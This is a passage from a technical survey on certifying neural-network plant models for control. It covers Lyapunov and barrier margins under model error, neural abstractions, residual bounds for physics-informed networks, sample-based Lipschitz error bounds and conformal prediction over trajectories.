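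With an exact linear model of the cart and pole, the method proved that the pole stays within 0.7 degrees of upright for false readings of up to about 0.07 degrees. This limit on false readings was 5.3 times the limit allowed by a proof based on the controller's Lipschitz constant. With a linear model fitted to 100 simulated runs and an allowance for its error, the certified region was almost as large, but the allowance may not cover everything a linear model leaves out. The theorem proves that the state stays bounded, but not that the pole settles.

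The experiments also indicate that simulating the loop with random disturbances isn't enough. With false readings of up to 0.07 degrees, the pole moved by no more than about 0.07 degrees in a million random steps, but a sequence designed to excite the loop's resonance moved it by 0.44 degrees. A model's errors aren't random either, and may push in the same direction for many steps.

### The margin in a Lyapunov proof

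A Lyapunov function V has to fall at every step of the real loop, although the verifier can calculate its change only for the model. Suppose the gradient of V is never larger than M, so that moving the state by a distance r changes V by at most Mr. The plant's next state is within ε of the model's, and therefore

V(F̂(x) + d) − V(x) ≤ V(F̂(x)) − V(x) + Mε.

V is certain to fall on the plant if its decrease on the model exceeds Mε.

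In the one-number loop with V(x) = |x|, M is 1 and the required margin is 0.05. The model reduces V by 0.5x from a positive state, which exceeds 0.05 only when x is above 0.1. It reduces V by 0.8|x| from a negative state, which exceeds 0.05 only when x is below −0.0625. The enlarged reachable sets approach these same limits.

The condition fails closer to 0, and at 0 the model's decrease in V is zero. A better V or a tighter verifier would not help, because the error bound allows the true system to be F̂ + 0.05, which settles at 0.1 instead of 0.

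A proof can still show that the state arrives in a small region and remains there. If V(F̂(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), then on the plant V is at most (1 − κ)V(x) + Mε after a step. Applying this repeatedly gives

V(x_k) ≤ (1 − κ)^k V(x₀) + Mε/κ.

The first term shrinks to zero over time. For the one-number loop, κ is 0.5, so the final region has radius 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Strictly, the loop gets within any distance greater than 0.1 in finitely many steps. Starting from 1, it gets within 0.11 in at most seven steps.

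Every state with V at or below ρ must also lie in D together with its input, and the disturbance must not push the loop out of this set of states. The second requirement holds if ε is at most κρ/M, and the engineer can use this bound to decide how accurate the plant network has to be. With ρ = 1, the one-number loop tolerates an ε of up to 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the final region has radius 1, so the proof shows only that the loop stays in [−1, 1].

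A barrier function is less sensitive to the error because it has no equilibrium condition. If the norm of its gradient is at most M, the verifier has to prove B(F̂(x)) ≤ −Mε wherever B(x) ≤ 0. For B(x) = |x| − 1, the largest value after one step of the model is −0.5, so ε can again be as large as 0.5. This time everything proved about the model also holds for the real plant, because the proof does not cover convergence.

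### Error bounds that depend on the state

The final region is large if a single ε has to cover the least accurate part of the domain. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that the bound can differ between regions, so that the limit on the disturbance depends on the state. Suppose the error in the one-number loop is at most 0.05 for |x| above 0.5 but at most 0.01 elsewhere. From [0, 1], the first step gives [−0.01, 0.55], because only states above 0.5 can have the larger error. The next two sets are [−0.012, 0.325] and [−0.0124, 0.1725]. The final region has a radius of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for a single bound of 0.05, because the larger error far from the target affects only how the loop gets there.

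Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build such a bound into the training and verification of a controller and a Lyapunov network. They work in continuous time, where the system is dx/dt = f(x, u) + Gd and the matrix G determines which state variables the disturbance affects. The size of d is at most ε(x), and V must satisfy

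∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)ᵀG‖ ε(x) < 0

everywhere in the verified region except within a distance μ of the equilibrium. The margin uses the gradient at each state instead of its largest value M, so it is smaller wherever V is flatter.

The state may eventually settle in a region larger than the excluded ball. For example, if V = x₁² + 4x₂² and μ = 0.1, V can be as large as 0.04 within the excluded ball. The guaranteed region then contains all states with V up to 0.04, and it extends to 0.2 along the x₁ axis.

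The table gives the results for six simulated systems, using Lyapunov networks with one hidden layer. The times are for the decrease condition alone, on a graphics processor.

| System | State variables | Largest disturbance | Excluded radius μ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | torque of 0.1 N m, plus friction | 0.3 | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle | 2 | turning rate of 0.1 per second | 0.2 | 1.9 s |
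| Third-order system | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | friction, about 0.01 m/s² on the cart | 0.05 | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | wind, 0.003 m/s² | 0.12 | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | force of 0.025 N | 0.24 | 9.5 h |

Wei and colleagues choose the excluded radius before training, and a verifier needs to exclude some states near the equilibrium even without a disturbance, so the radius does not measure the effect of the disturbance alone.

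All six plants are known equations, so the experiments do not test the method on a neural plant model. Wei and colleagues explain how it would apply to one, by treating the difference between the plant and the model as d. Their assumptions require a smooth model, so the plant network could use tanh but not ReLU. The required accuracy could be a greater obstacle. The quadrotor's certificate tolerates an error of 0.003 m/s² in horizontal acceleration and none in the other variables, whereas a trained network would usually have some error in all of them.

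An error bound that shrinks to zero at the equilibrium would restore convergence. If the error in the one-number loop were at most 0.05|x|, V would fall from |x| to at most 0.55|x| at every step, and x would tend to 0. Wei and colleagues derive a bound of this form from Lipschitz constants for the model error, assuming that the error is exactly zero at the equilibrium. The plant must therefore rest where the model predicts under the same input. A quadrotor slightly heavier than its model would violate this assumption, because the thrust that holds the model in place would let the real machine sink.

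## Certifying the error when the true equations are known

The proofs in the previous section depend on a valid bound ε on the model error. An engineer who knows the plant's equations can prove such a bound by having a solver compare the equations with the network over the whole validity domain.

The main reason to train a network when the equations are available is that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. If the network gives the state's rate of change, its dynamics in each region have the form dx/dt = Ax + b, and mature tools exist for linear dynamics. A proof about the original equations would need no ε, but tools built for general nonlinear equations can fail when those equations contain nested exponentials and sines, or square roots whose slope is infinite at zero.

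### Neural abstractions

Engineers replaced nonlinear equations with piecewise linear ones before they used neural networks to do so. They usually divided the state space into a regular mesh and fitted a linear function in each cell, but the number of cells grows exponentially as the mesh gets finer. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) use a ReLU network instead, and training determines the regions. They call the network a neural abstraction once they have proved a bound on its error.

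Their method alternates between training the network on a finite sample of states and using the SMT solver dReal to search the whole domain for a state where the error exceeds ε. If dReal finds one, the method adds that state and others near it to the sample and resumes training. If dReal proves that no such state exists, ε is a valid bound on the error.

One of their benchmarks is a water tank with a constant inflow and an outflow that grows with the water level x:

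dx/dt = 1.5 − √x.

Suppose the domain runs from 1 to 4, ε is 0.05, and the first sample contains only the two end points. A straight line fits both exactly, so the training error is zero. But at x = 2.25 the line predicts a rate of 0.083 and the true rate is 0. The solver can return this state as a counterexample. After retraining, the model might consist of two lines that meet there:

dx/dt ≈ 0.9 − 0.4x for x up to 2.25

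dx/dt ≈ 0.643 − 0.286x for x above 2.25.

The largest error is now 0.025, at x = 1.56, so the solver finds no counterexample and ε = 0.05 is proved.

The next step turns the network into a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between a finite number of modes, each with its own equation. Each mode corresponds to one on/off setting of the ReLUs and applies in the region where that setting occurs. The tank model has two modes, and an unknown disturbance of up to 0.05 is added to each equation. Most settings never occur. Abate and colleagues find the ones that do by fixing one neuron at a time and dropping any branch whose region is empty.

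SpaceEx, a tool for hybrid automata with linear dynamics, then computes the reachable sets. Abate and colleagues compared this procedure with Flow\*, which computes flowpipes from the original equations using Taylor models. Each task was to prove that the system avoids a set of bad states for one to two time units. The times are in seconds.

| System | Flow\* | Neural abstraction, total | Proving ε | SpaceEx | Modes |
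|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 | 215 | 194 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Steam governor | 62 | 219 | 177 | 0.5 | 29 |
| Exponential | failed after 1,034 | 308 | 278 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Water tank | no result | 49 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Infinite slope 1 | no result | 19 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Infinite slope 2 | no result | 59 | 15 | 5.1 | 32 |

Flow\* was much faster on the two systems with well-behaved equations. On the exponential system, whose equation contains the sine of an exponential of a cubic, its error grew out of control before the end of the run. Flow\* needs derivatives, so it can't handle the last three systems, which contain roots whose slope is infinite at zero. A neural abstraction needs only a bound on the difference between two functions, so it works on these systems too.

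The total times also include work that an engineer has to do only once. The error bound covers the whole domain, so the engineer can reuse the same abstraction for other starting sets and bad states, and each new check takes a few seconds in SpaceEx.

Abate and colleagues also compared their networks with regular meshes. On the exponential system, a mesh of 128 cells had an error bound of 0.86, while networks with an average of 75 regions had an average bound of 0.15. Part of this difference may arise because the mesh bound comes from a general formula based on second derivatives, which can overestimate the error, whereas the solver checks each network's actual error.

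### Simpler and smoother abstractions

A more accurate abstraction is not always easier to analyse. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares ReLU networks with two alternatives, one that predicts a constant rate of change in each region and one that uses smooth sigmoid functions and has no regions. The table gives averages for the second infinite-slope system over one time unit, with error bounds summed over the two state variables.

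| Type of network | Error bound | Modes | Time for reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | 1.97 | 73 | 16 s |
| ReLU | 0.12 | 24 | 4.4 s |
| Sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 266 s |

The piecewise constant model has the simplest equations but took longer than the ReLU model, probably because its large error widens the reachable sets, so the analysis has to handle more modes. Edwards and colleagues reduce this problem by proving a separate, smaller error bound for each mode.

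Edwards and colleagues also abstracted a neural ODE with three hidden layers of tanh neurons, which they had trained on data from a two-variable system. Flow\* took 205 seconds to compute the neural ODE's reachable sets. Training a five-neuron ReLU network to approximate it, proving the error bound and computing the smaller network's reachable sets took 18 seconds on average. An engineer could use the same approach on a neural plant model that is too complex to verify. If the original network is within ε₁ of the plant and the smaller one is within ε₂ of the original, the smaller one is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the plant. Edwards and colleagues prove only the ε₂ bound.

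### Replacing nonlinear equations with linear bounds

On the first three systems in the comparison with Flow\*, dReal took up most of the running time. It has to handle the network and the nonlinear equations together, which limits the size of the network. Mathiesen and colleagues avoid this by enclosing the equations between linear functions before passing them to the solver.

They divide the domain into boxes. In each box they replace f with its tangent at the centre c and compute an interval [r, R] that is guaranteed to contain the difference between f and the tangent. For a system with one state variable, this means

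f(c) + f′(c)(x − c) + r ≤ f(x) ≤ f(c) + f′(c)(x − c) + R

for every x in the box. With several variables the tangent becomes a plane, and each output has its own interval. If a function bends the same way throughout the box, as the square root does, the tangent is furthest from it at one of the ends. The method then needs no bound on second derivatives, and it works even next to a point of infinite slope.

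For each output, the solver Marabou searches the box for a state where the upper bound on f exceeds the network's output by ε or more, and then for a state where the network's output exceeds the lower bound by ε or more. Both checks involve only linear functions and ReLUs. If neither state exists, that output's error is below ε throughout the box.

For the two-line tank model with ε = 0.05, the first box is [1, 4]. The tangent at 2.5 is up to 0.107 too low, which is more than ε, so the method splits the box without calling the solver. On [1, 2.5], the tangent at 1.75 is at most 0.039 too low, and the two checks give maximum differences of 0.028 and 0.039. The differences on [2.5, 4] are smaller, so two boxes are enough to prove the bound.

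A check can also fail because the linear limits are too loose, so the method evaluates the original equation at any state the solver returns. Suppose ε is 0.02, which is less than the model's true maximum error of 0.025. After two splits the method reaches the box [1, 1.75]. At x = 1.28 the linear limit allows an error of 0.0201, but the actual error is 0.0194, so the counterexample is spurious and the method splits the box again. At x = 1.75 the actual error is 0.0229, so that counterexample is real. The method then marks the box as uncertifiable and moves on to the others.

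The method splits a box along the variable that contributes most to the gap between f and its tangent. It treats each output separately. In the jet engine model, for example, one of the two equations is linear, so its tangent is exact and only the other equation requires small boxes. The boxes are independent, so several processors can work on them at once.

The linear limits can also be computed from the value at the centre and a Lipschitz constant, but they are then much looser than limits from tangents. On [1, 2.5] the tank equation has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, which guarantees only that f is within 0.375 of its value at the centre. The tangent leaves an uncertainty of only 0.039.

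Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with dReal on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Their method certified the whole domain in every case.

| System | Inputs | ε | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 s | 458.91 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.165 | 0.35 s | 234.52 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19.27 s | over 1 hour |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.04 | 3.92 s | over 1 hour |
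| Infinite slope 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 2.14 s | over 1 hour |
| Infinite slope 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 11.93 s | over 1 hour |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | 48.76 s | over 1 hour |
| Sine system | 2 | 0.02 | 69.06 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69.47 s | over 1 hour |
| Spacecraft | 7 | not stated | 94.51 s | over 1 hour |

On the water tank, the new method was about 820 times faster. The experiments ran on an eight-core machine, so parallel processing can explain only a small part of this. With 12 neurons, both methods took 0.02 seconds on the water tank, but on the steam governor the new method took 0.18 seconds and the other took 39.37. Verifying larger networks matters because they can be more accurate. The proved error for the water tank was 0.097 with 12 neurons and 0.007 with the larger network.

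The spacecraft result is harder to judge because Mathiesen and colleagues do not give its ε, and a loose ε is much easier to prove than a tight one. It is still the most relevant to control, since its seven inputs are five state variables and two control inputs, the size and angle of the thrust. A bound over all seven holds for any controller whose commands stay within the domain. An engineer with a fixed controller π could instead compare F̂(x) with f(x, π(x)), which would remove two dimensions but require a new proof whenever the controller changed.

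None of these experiments verifies a safety property. SpaceEx might have trouble with the larger networks, since tools of its kind rarely handle more than about a hundred modes. Bound propagation may suit those networks better because it does not need to list the modes.

### Average error and worst-case error

An experiment by Mathiesen and colleagues shows that a low average error can be far from a guarantee. The network predicts 50 future states of a two-variable system at once. It uses a Koopman model, which maps the state into a space with more dimensions, advances it there by repeated multiplication by a single matrix, and maps the results back. The training set contained 10,500 simulated trajectories. The system has an exact solution, so the method could compare every prediction with the true state.

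The mean squared error on the validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. With a tolerance of 0.1, more than twice that, the method still found 29 counterexamples. All 29 came from two starting states near a corner of the domain, where training data are often sparse. One bad starting state can make many of the 50 predictions inaccurate.

The method certified 99.03% of the domain in under three minutes. The rest may not all be inaccurate, since one counterexample rules out a whole box. dReal would have returned a single counterexample without showing where the network is accurate. With a map of the certified region, an engineer can train the network further near the corner, accept a larger ε there, or, if the reachable sets stay inside the certified region, use only that region as the validity domain.

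In the most computationally demanding test, neither function was simple. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables, and then trained a second network with five layers of 128 neurons to imitate the first. Proving that the two differ by at most 0.6 took 89 hours and 13 minutes and involved 3,504,327 boxes, or about 11 per second. Each variable has a range of 60, so the proved bound is 1% of the range. The larger network stands in for the known equations here, so the proof does not limit the larger network's error relative to the Lorenz equations.

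### Networks that represent the solution

The networks above approximate the right-hand side of an equation or the states it produces, and their training data come from evaluating or simulating the equation. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) instead learns a solution from the equation itself, as a function of time and often of position. Training minimises the residual, the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation, at a finite number of sample points. Checking the residual does not require the true solution.

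The residual can be small at the sample points and large elsewhere. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) extends CROWN to a network's derivatives to bound the residual over the whole domain. The method, ∂-CROWN, repeatedly splits the part of the domain where the proved bound is furthest from the sampled values. The paper applies it to four partial differential equations.

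| Equation | Largest squared residual, 10⁴ samples | Same, 10⁶ samples | Proved limit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

For diffusion–sorption, which describes how pollutants spread through groundwater, the network looked excellent when tested on 10,000 samples, but testing it on a million showed that it fails badly somewhere. The proofs took days or weeks on a laptop, whereas training the Burgers network took only 13 minutes.

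A bound on the residual does not by itself bound the error of the solution, and Eiras and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee on that error. The residual and the error can differ widely. The Allen–Cahn network had a large residual, but its mean error against a numerical solution was only 0.0079.

For an ordinary differential equation dx/dt = g(x), the previous section's continuous-time formula for accumulated error connects the two. If the residual is at most ρ, g has Lipschitz constant L, and the network starts from the correct state, the error after time T is at most

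ρ(e^{LT} − 1)/L.

With ρ = 0.1, L = 2 and a sampling period of 0.1, the error after one period is at most 0.011. If the bound holds for every starting state and input in the validity domain, this number can serve as the ε of a next-state model.

Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) study this step from residual to solution more generally in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*. They show that it can fail if the residual is known only at sample points. In their example, the correct solution is zero everywhere. The approximations are zero at every sample point but rise to 1 in between, so the training error is zero and the maximum error is 1, however many points there are. As the points get closer together, the approximations need ever steeper slopes, so a fixed limit on the network's Lipschitz constant rules them out. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that under such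 a limit, a training error that tends to zero implies convergence to the true solution. For individual networks, they use verification tools to bound the residual and the errors in the initial and boundary conditions, and convert these bounds into a bound on the solution error.

These conversions depend on constants such as L. Tanaka and Yatabe (*Learn and Verify*, 2026) point out that implementations often estimate the constants from sample points, which brings back the original problem. They avoid the constants by training two further networks, one intended to lie below the true solution and one above it. For dx/dt = −x with x(0) = 1, for example, the function 1 − t starts at 1 and always decreases at least as fast as the equation requires, so it stays at or below the solution. The function 1 − t + t²/2 also starts at 1 but never decreases faster than required, so it stays at or above the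 solution. At t = 0.1 the solution must therefore lie between 0.9 and 0.905. Tanaka and Yatabe check the corresponding inequalities for their networks over the whole time interval, using interval arithmetic that also accounts for rounding errors. Their method covers equations with a single state variable.

Solving the equations on a mesh introduces another error. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) first bounds the network's distance from the solution of the mesh equations, then adds a term for the difference between that solution and the continuous one.

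Certificate functions can also be solutions of differential equations. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, considers networks trained to solve the Lyapunov equation, whose solution is a Lyapunov function. A proven one-sided bound on the residual makes the network itself a valid Lyapunov function, even if it differs from the exact solution. For the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which describes optimal control, a residual bound also limits how much worse the resulting controller is than the best possible one.

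All these bounds compare a network with equations, not with a physical device. If the equations can be wrong by up to η, a proof about the device must use an error bound of ε + η, and η has to come from measurements.

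## Bounding the error from measured data

Measurements give a network's error only at the recorded states and inputs. To bound the error between those points, an engineer can assume a limit on how fast the plant's behaviour changes from one point to another, which gives a bound for the whole validity domain. Alternatively, the engineer can accept a bound that holds only with some probability.

### Covering the domain with samples

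Write z for a pair of state and input, and let z_i be a recorded pair where the measured error is at most α. If z lies within a distance δ of z_i, then

‖f(z) − f̂(z)‖ ≤ ‖f(z) − f(z_i)‖ + ‖f(z_i) − f̂(z_i)‖ + ‖f̂(z_i) − f̂(z)‖ ≤ K_f δ + α + K_f̂ δ,

where K_f and K_f̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the model. If every pair in D has a sample this close, ε = α + (K_f + K_f̂)δ is a model error bound on D.

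An engineer can compute the model's Lipschitz constant from the network's weights. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a quick but often loose upper bound. For the scalar model f̂(x, u) = ReLU(x + u) − ReLU(−x − u) + 0.3 ReLU(x), with distances measured by the largest difference in any variable, the product is 2 · 2.3 = 4.6, while the true constant is 2.3. Optimisation methods such as LipSDP give tighter bounds for small networks. An engineer can also limit the constant by design. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, describes spectrally normalised networks and other architectures with a limited Lipschitz constant, which researchers have combined with Lyapunov methods.

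The steepest slope between two recorded pairs gives only a lower bound on the plant's Lipschitz constant K_f, because K_f also depends on what the plant does between the samples. An upper bound has to come from knowledge of the machine. In a simple pendulum, for example, gravity changes the angular acceleration by at most g/l per radian, so knowing only that the length l is at least 0.5 metres gives an upper bound of 19.6 for that term. Some plants, such as the one with the mechanical catch at 0.7, have no Lipschitz constant because their next state jumps.

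Even when K_f is known, the proof can require too many samples to collect. Suppose both constants are 2, α is 0.01 and the proof needs ε = 0.05. Then 4δ can be at most 0.04, so δ can be at most 0.01. Grid samples can therefore be 0.02 apart, and covering the interval from −1 to 1 takes 100 of them. Two variables need 100² = 10⁴ samples. A quadrotor with 12 state variables and 4 inputs needs 100¹⁶ = 10³², and collecting them at a billion samples a second would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ years. If the controller is fixed, only the pairs (x, π(x)) matter, but a grid over the 12 state variables still has 10²⁴ points. A real quadrotor also can't be placed in most of these states on demand.

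### A controller certified from samples

In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022), Zhou, Quartz and colleagues use the covering bound to prove stability for plants they treat as unknown. They train a network with one hidden layer of 100 to 200 neurons to predict the state's rate of change. They then train a controller and a Lyapunov network V with six hidden neurons, and use dReal to search for states where V does not fall at a rate of at least β along the model's trajectories. They add any such states to the training set. Once dReal finds no more, V also falls along the plant's trajectories, provided that β exceeds the Lyapunov margin Mε, where M is an upper bound on the size of V's gradient.

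With a constant ε, one can normally prove convergence only to a region around the target. Zhou and colleagues prove convergence to the target itself because they assume more about the plant near it. The engineer has to know the plant's linearisation at the target as well as K_f. dReal does not check a small ball around the target, and Zhou and colleagues assume that a standard linear design, with its quadratic Lyapunov function, guarantees convergence from everywhere in that ball. They also assume that some level set of V contains the ball and lies inside the region where this guarantee holds. Without this condition, the state could leave the ball and settle outside it.

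The method was tested on three systems, each with two state variables. The table gives the constants for two of the systems. The error bound and the required margin can be calculated from the other columns.

| | Van der Pol oscillator | Unicycle following a path |
|---|---|---|
| K_f | 3.46 | 45 |
| K_f̂ | 5.20 | 108 |
| δ | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| α | 0.0085 | 0.007 |
| Error bound ε | 0.0128 | 0.0223 |
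| Gradient limit M | 1.25 | 4.43 |
| Required margin Mε | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| β | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Radius of the excluded ball | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The oscillator has no input, and 9 million samples cover a square with sides of length 3. If the samples form a 3,000 by 3,000 grid, they are 0.001 apart along each axis, which matches the stated δ. The largest diagonal distance from a point in the square to its nearest sample is then about 0.0007, and β still exceeds the margin.

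The unicycle is harder to assess. Its two state variables range from −0.8 to 0.8 and its input from −5 to 5, so a grid fine enough for the stated δ would have 8,000 · 8,000 · 50,000 points, or about 3 × 10¹². Zhou and colleagues do not report how many samples they used, but they probably did not have that many. They point out that the samples used to measure α need not be training samples, so an engineer can train the network, which is the slow step, on a modest data set and then measure its error on a much larger one.

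The network is also much steeper than necessary. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can approximate the plant as closely as desired with a Lipschitz constant only slightly above the plant's (with distances measured by the largest difference in any variable). The network trained for the unicycle has a constant of 108, while the plant's is below 45. If training could reduce the network's constant to 45 without raising α, the same ε would allow a δ 1.7 times as large, and the three-variable grid would need about a fifth as many points.

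For the oscillator, the certified region of attraction is larger than the one from a standard linear design and comparable to the one the same method finds with the true equations. The regions for the unicycle and an inverted pendulum are also larger than those from linear designs. For the unicycle, though, Zhou and colleagues limited the linear design's region by assuming it is valid only for angles under 20 degrees, so part of the advantage comes from that choice. They also calculated the unicycle's K_f from the derivatives of its true equations, which an engineer with only measurements would not have.

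### Measurement noise

The covering bound above assumes exact measurements. If a sensor can misreport the next state by up to η, a measured error of α means a true error of at most α + η, and the bound becomes

ε = α + η + (K_f + K_f̂)δ.

In the earlier example with a target of 0.05, an η of 0.02 halves the allowed δ to 0.005. A system with two variables then needs four times as many samples, and the quadrotor, with sixteen, needs 65,536 times as many. If η is 0.04 or more, no amount of data is enough. An error of up to η_z in the recorded state and input adds K_f η_z to the bound, because the plant started from a slightly different state and input from those recorded.

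Measurement error is a bigger problem for models that predict rates of change, since engineers often have to calculate the rates from successive positions. If each position is accurate to within 0.001 and the readings are 0.01 seconds apart, the calculated speed can be off by 0.2. If the noise has no known limit, as with the Gaussian noise in many sensor models, the engineer can bound the error only with some probability.

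### Estimating the constant from samples

The covering bound adds the two Lipschitz constants as if the plant and the model might slope in opposite directions. A well-trained model slopes nearly the same way as the plant. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, therefore use the Lipschitz constant L of the difference f − f̂, which gives

ε = Lδ + α.

In the earlier example, adding the constants gave an L of 4. If L is instead 0.1, δ can be 0.4, so three samples per axis are enough. The quadrotor then needs 3¹⁶ samples, or about 43 million, instead of 10³².

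L depends on the unknown plant, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it statistically. They draw many pairs of samples, calculate the slope of the model's error between the two members of each pair, and keep the steepest. They repeat this to collect a set of maxima. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed when each comes from a very large number of draws. One possible distribution, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit, which equals L if the maxima follow that distribution. They fit this distribution, check the fit with a standard test, and add a margin so that the estimate exceeds the true L with a chosen probability, in their case 97.5%. Their planner needs three such constants, so its guarantee holds with probability 0.975³, or about 93%. If all three estimates are high enough, the guarantee covers every plan in the domain for all time.

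| Plant | States and inputs | Samples for training and for L | Estimated L | ε | Worst tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system | 4 | 9,000 and 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor, six inputs | 12 | 9 million and 1 million | 0.216 | 0.134 | about 0.01 |
| Robot arm | 14 | 2,475 and 275 | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 14 | 15,266 and 1,696 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

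All four plants are simulated. In every case, the plant stayed within ε of its plan when the controller corrected for errors. A planner that ignored the bound did far worse on the quadrotor, with an average tracking error above 10.

The arm needs only a few thousand samples in 14 dimensions because the bound covers just part of the space of states and inputs. Knuth and colleagues define this domain as a union of balls around the training data, most of which come from an expert's movements and small variations on them. This avoids the exponential growth in samples with dimension, but the plan has to stay close to the data.

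The 97.5% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the theory describes the limit of infinitely many draws and 275 samples are few for finding the steepest slope in 14 dimensions. Passing the test means only that the data do not clearly contradict the assumed distribution. A set of 1,000 samples that misses the catch at 0.7 would show no error anywhere, so the estimated L would be zero. Noise can instead make the estimate too large. If two samples are 0.001 apart and their measured errors differ by 0.04 through noise alone, the slope between them is 40. Knuth and colleagues note that two samples with identical inputs and different outputs make the calculated slope infinite, so they assume a deterministic plant.

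### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no Lipschitz constant. The engineer gives each of n calibration examples a score, here the size of the model's error, and chooses an acceptable failure probability p. The bound is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (1 − p)(n + 1), rounded up.

If a new example is drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its score is at most this bound with probability at least 1 − p.

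With 900 examples and p = 0.1, k is 0.9 · 901 = 810.9, rounded up to 811. The new score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 901, so the chance that it does not exceed the 811th smallest calibration score is at least 811/901, just over 90%. This argument works for any model, any number of variables, and noisy plants. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 900, the true probability typically lies between 88% and 92%.

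A smaller failure probability needs more data. If k equals n + 1, no calibration score is large enough and the bound is infinite. A finite bound therefore requires at least 999 examples for p = 0.001 and at least 999,999 for p = 0.000001.

A conformal bound allows some errors to exceed it and does not limit by how much, so it is not a model error bound in the sense of the earlier proofs. For the plant with the catch, a conformal bound with p = 0.1 would almost certainly be zero, and it would be correct for 99.9% of states.

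The errors can also be concentrated, since a model can meet a 90% guarantee while being accurate for nine tenths of the starting states and badly wrong for the rest. Making the bound depend on the state and input can reduce this problem. In *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), where the plant model works on a compressed representation of camera images, a second network predicts the shape of the likely error for each state and input. Calibration then scales these shapes until they contain enough of the observed errors. The average guarantee holds even if the second network is inaccurate, but a poor one makes the shapes larger than necessary.

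### From a single step to a whole trajectory

If each example is a single transition, a p of 0.1 allows the bound to fail on one step in ten. A proof over 50 steps needs the bound to hold at all 50. Adding up the failure probabilities gives 50 · 0.1 = 5, which is greater than 1 and so guarantees nothing. To keep the total at 10%, each step can have a failure probability of only 0.002. With 1,000 calibration trajectories, the bound for each step is then the second-largest error observed at that step. Beyond 100 steps, 1,000 trajectories are too few for any finite bound of this kind.

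The alternative is to treat a whole trajectory as one example and use its largest one-step error as the score. The bound then covers every step of a new trajectory with probability at least 1 − p. The earlier proofs can use this bound directly. For example, if a conformal calculation gives ε = 0.05 with p = 0.1 for the one-number loop, then with probability at least 90% a new trajectory satisfies ‖d_k‖ ≤ 0.05 at every step, and its states lie in the enlarged reachable sets computed for that ε. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates on entire motion-planning problems, each with a goal to reach and obstacles to avoid.

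*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a loop in which both the controller and the plant model are neural networks. It connects the result to the plant, whereas the proofs from the earlier method that trains controllers for long verified horizons hold only for the model. The new method predicts the states after 1, 2, 3 and more steps directly from a known starting state, rather than enlarging the reachable sets step by step, and calibrates the error of each prediction against real trajectories. The plant's state after t steps then lies within a calibrated distance η_t of the prediction, with one overall probability for the whole horizon.

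Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration trajectories and p = 0.1. They tried two ways of covering the whole horizon. One divides p among the steps as above. The other takes the largest weighted error along each trajectory as the score, and uses 100 of the trajectories to choose the weights and 900 to compute the bound. The two gave nearly the same results in most cases. Ma and colleagues then drew 2,000 more starting states and counted how many had predicted sets that avoid all unsafe states. If v is that fraction, their theorem puts the probability that the plant stays safe at no less than

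(v − 0.030) · 0.9 · 0.95.

The 0.030 allows for the sampling error from using only 2,000 starting states, the 0.9 is the conformal probability, and the 0.95 is the confidence in the count. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the formula gives only (1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95 = 82.9%.

The theorem assumes that the 90% probability holds separately for every starting state, while conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. The difference matters if the model's errors are concentrated among the starting states that pass. Subtracting the 10% failure probability from the fraction of starting states that pass, instead of multiplying that fraction by 0.9, avoids the assumption. When nearly all starting states pass, this lowers the result only slightly, and the highest possible result falls to 82.6%.

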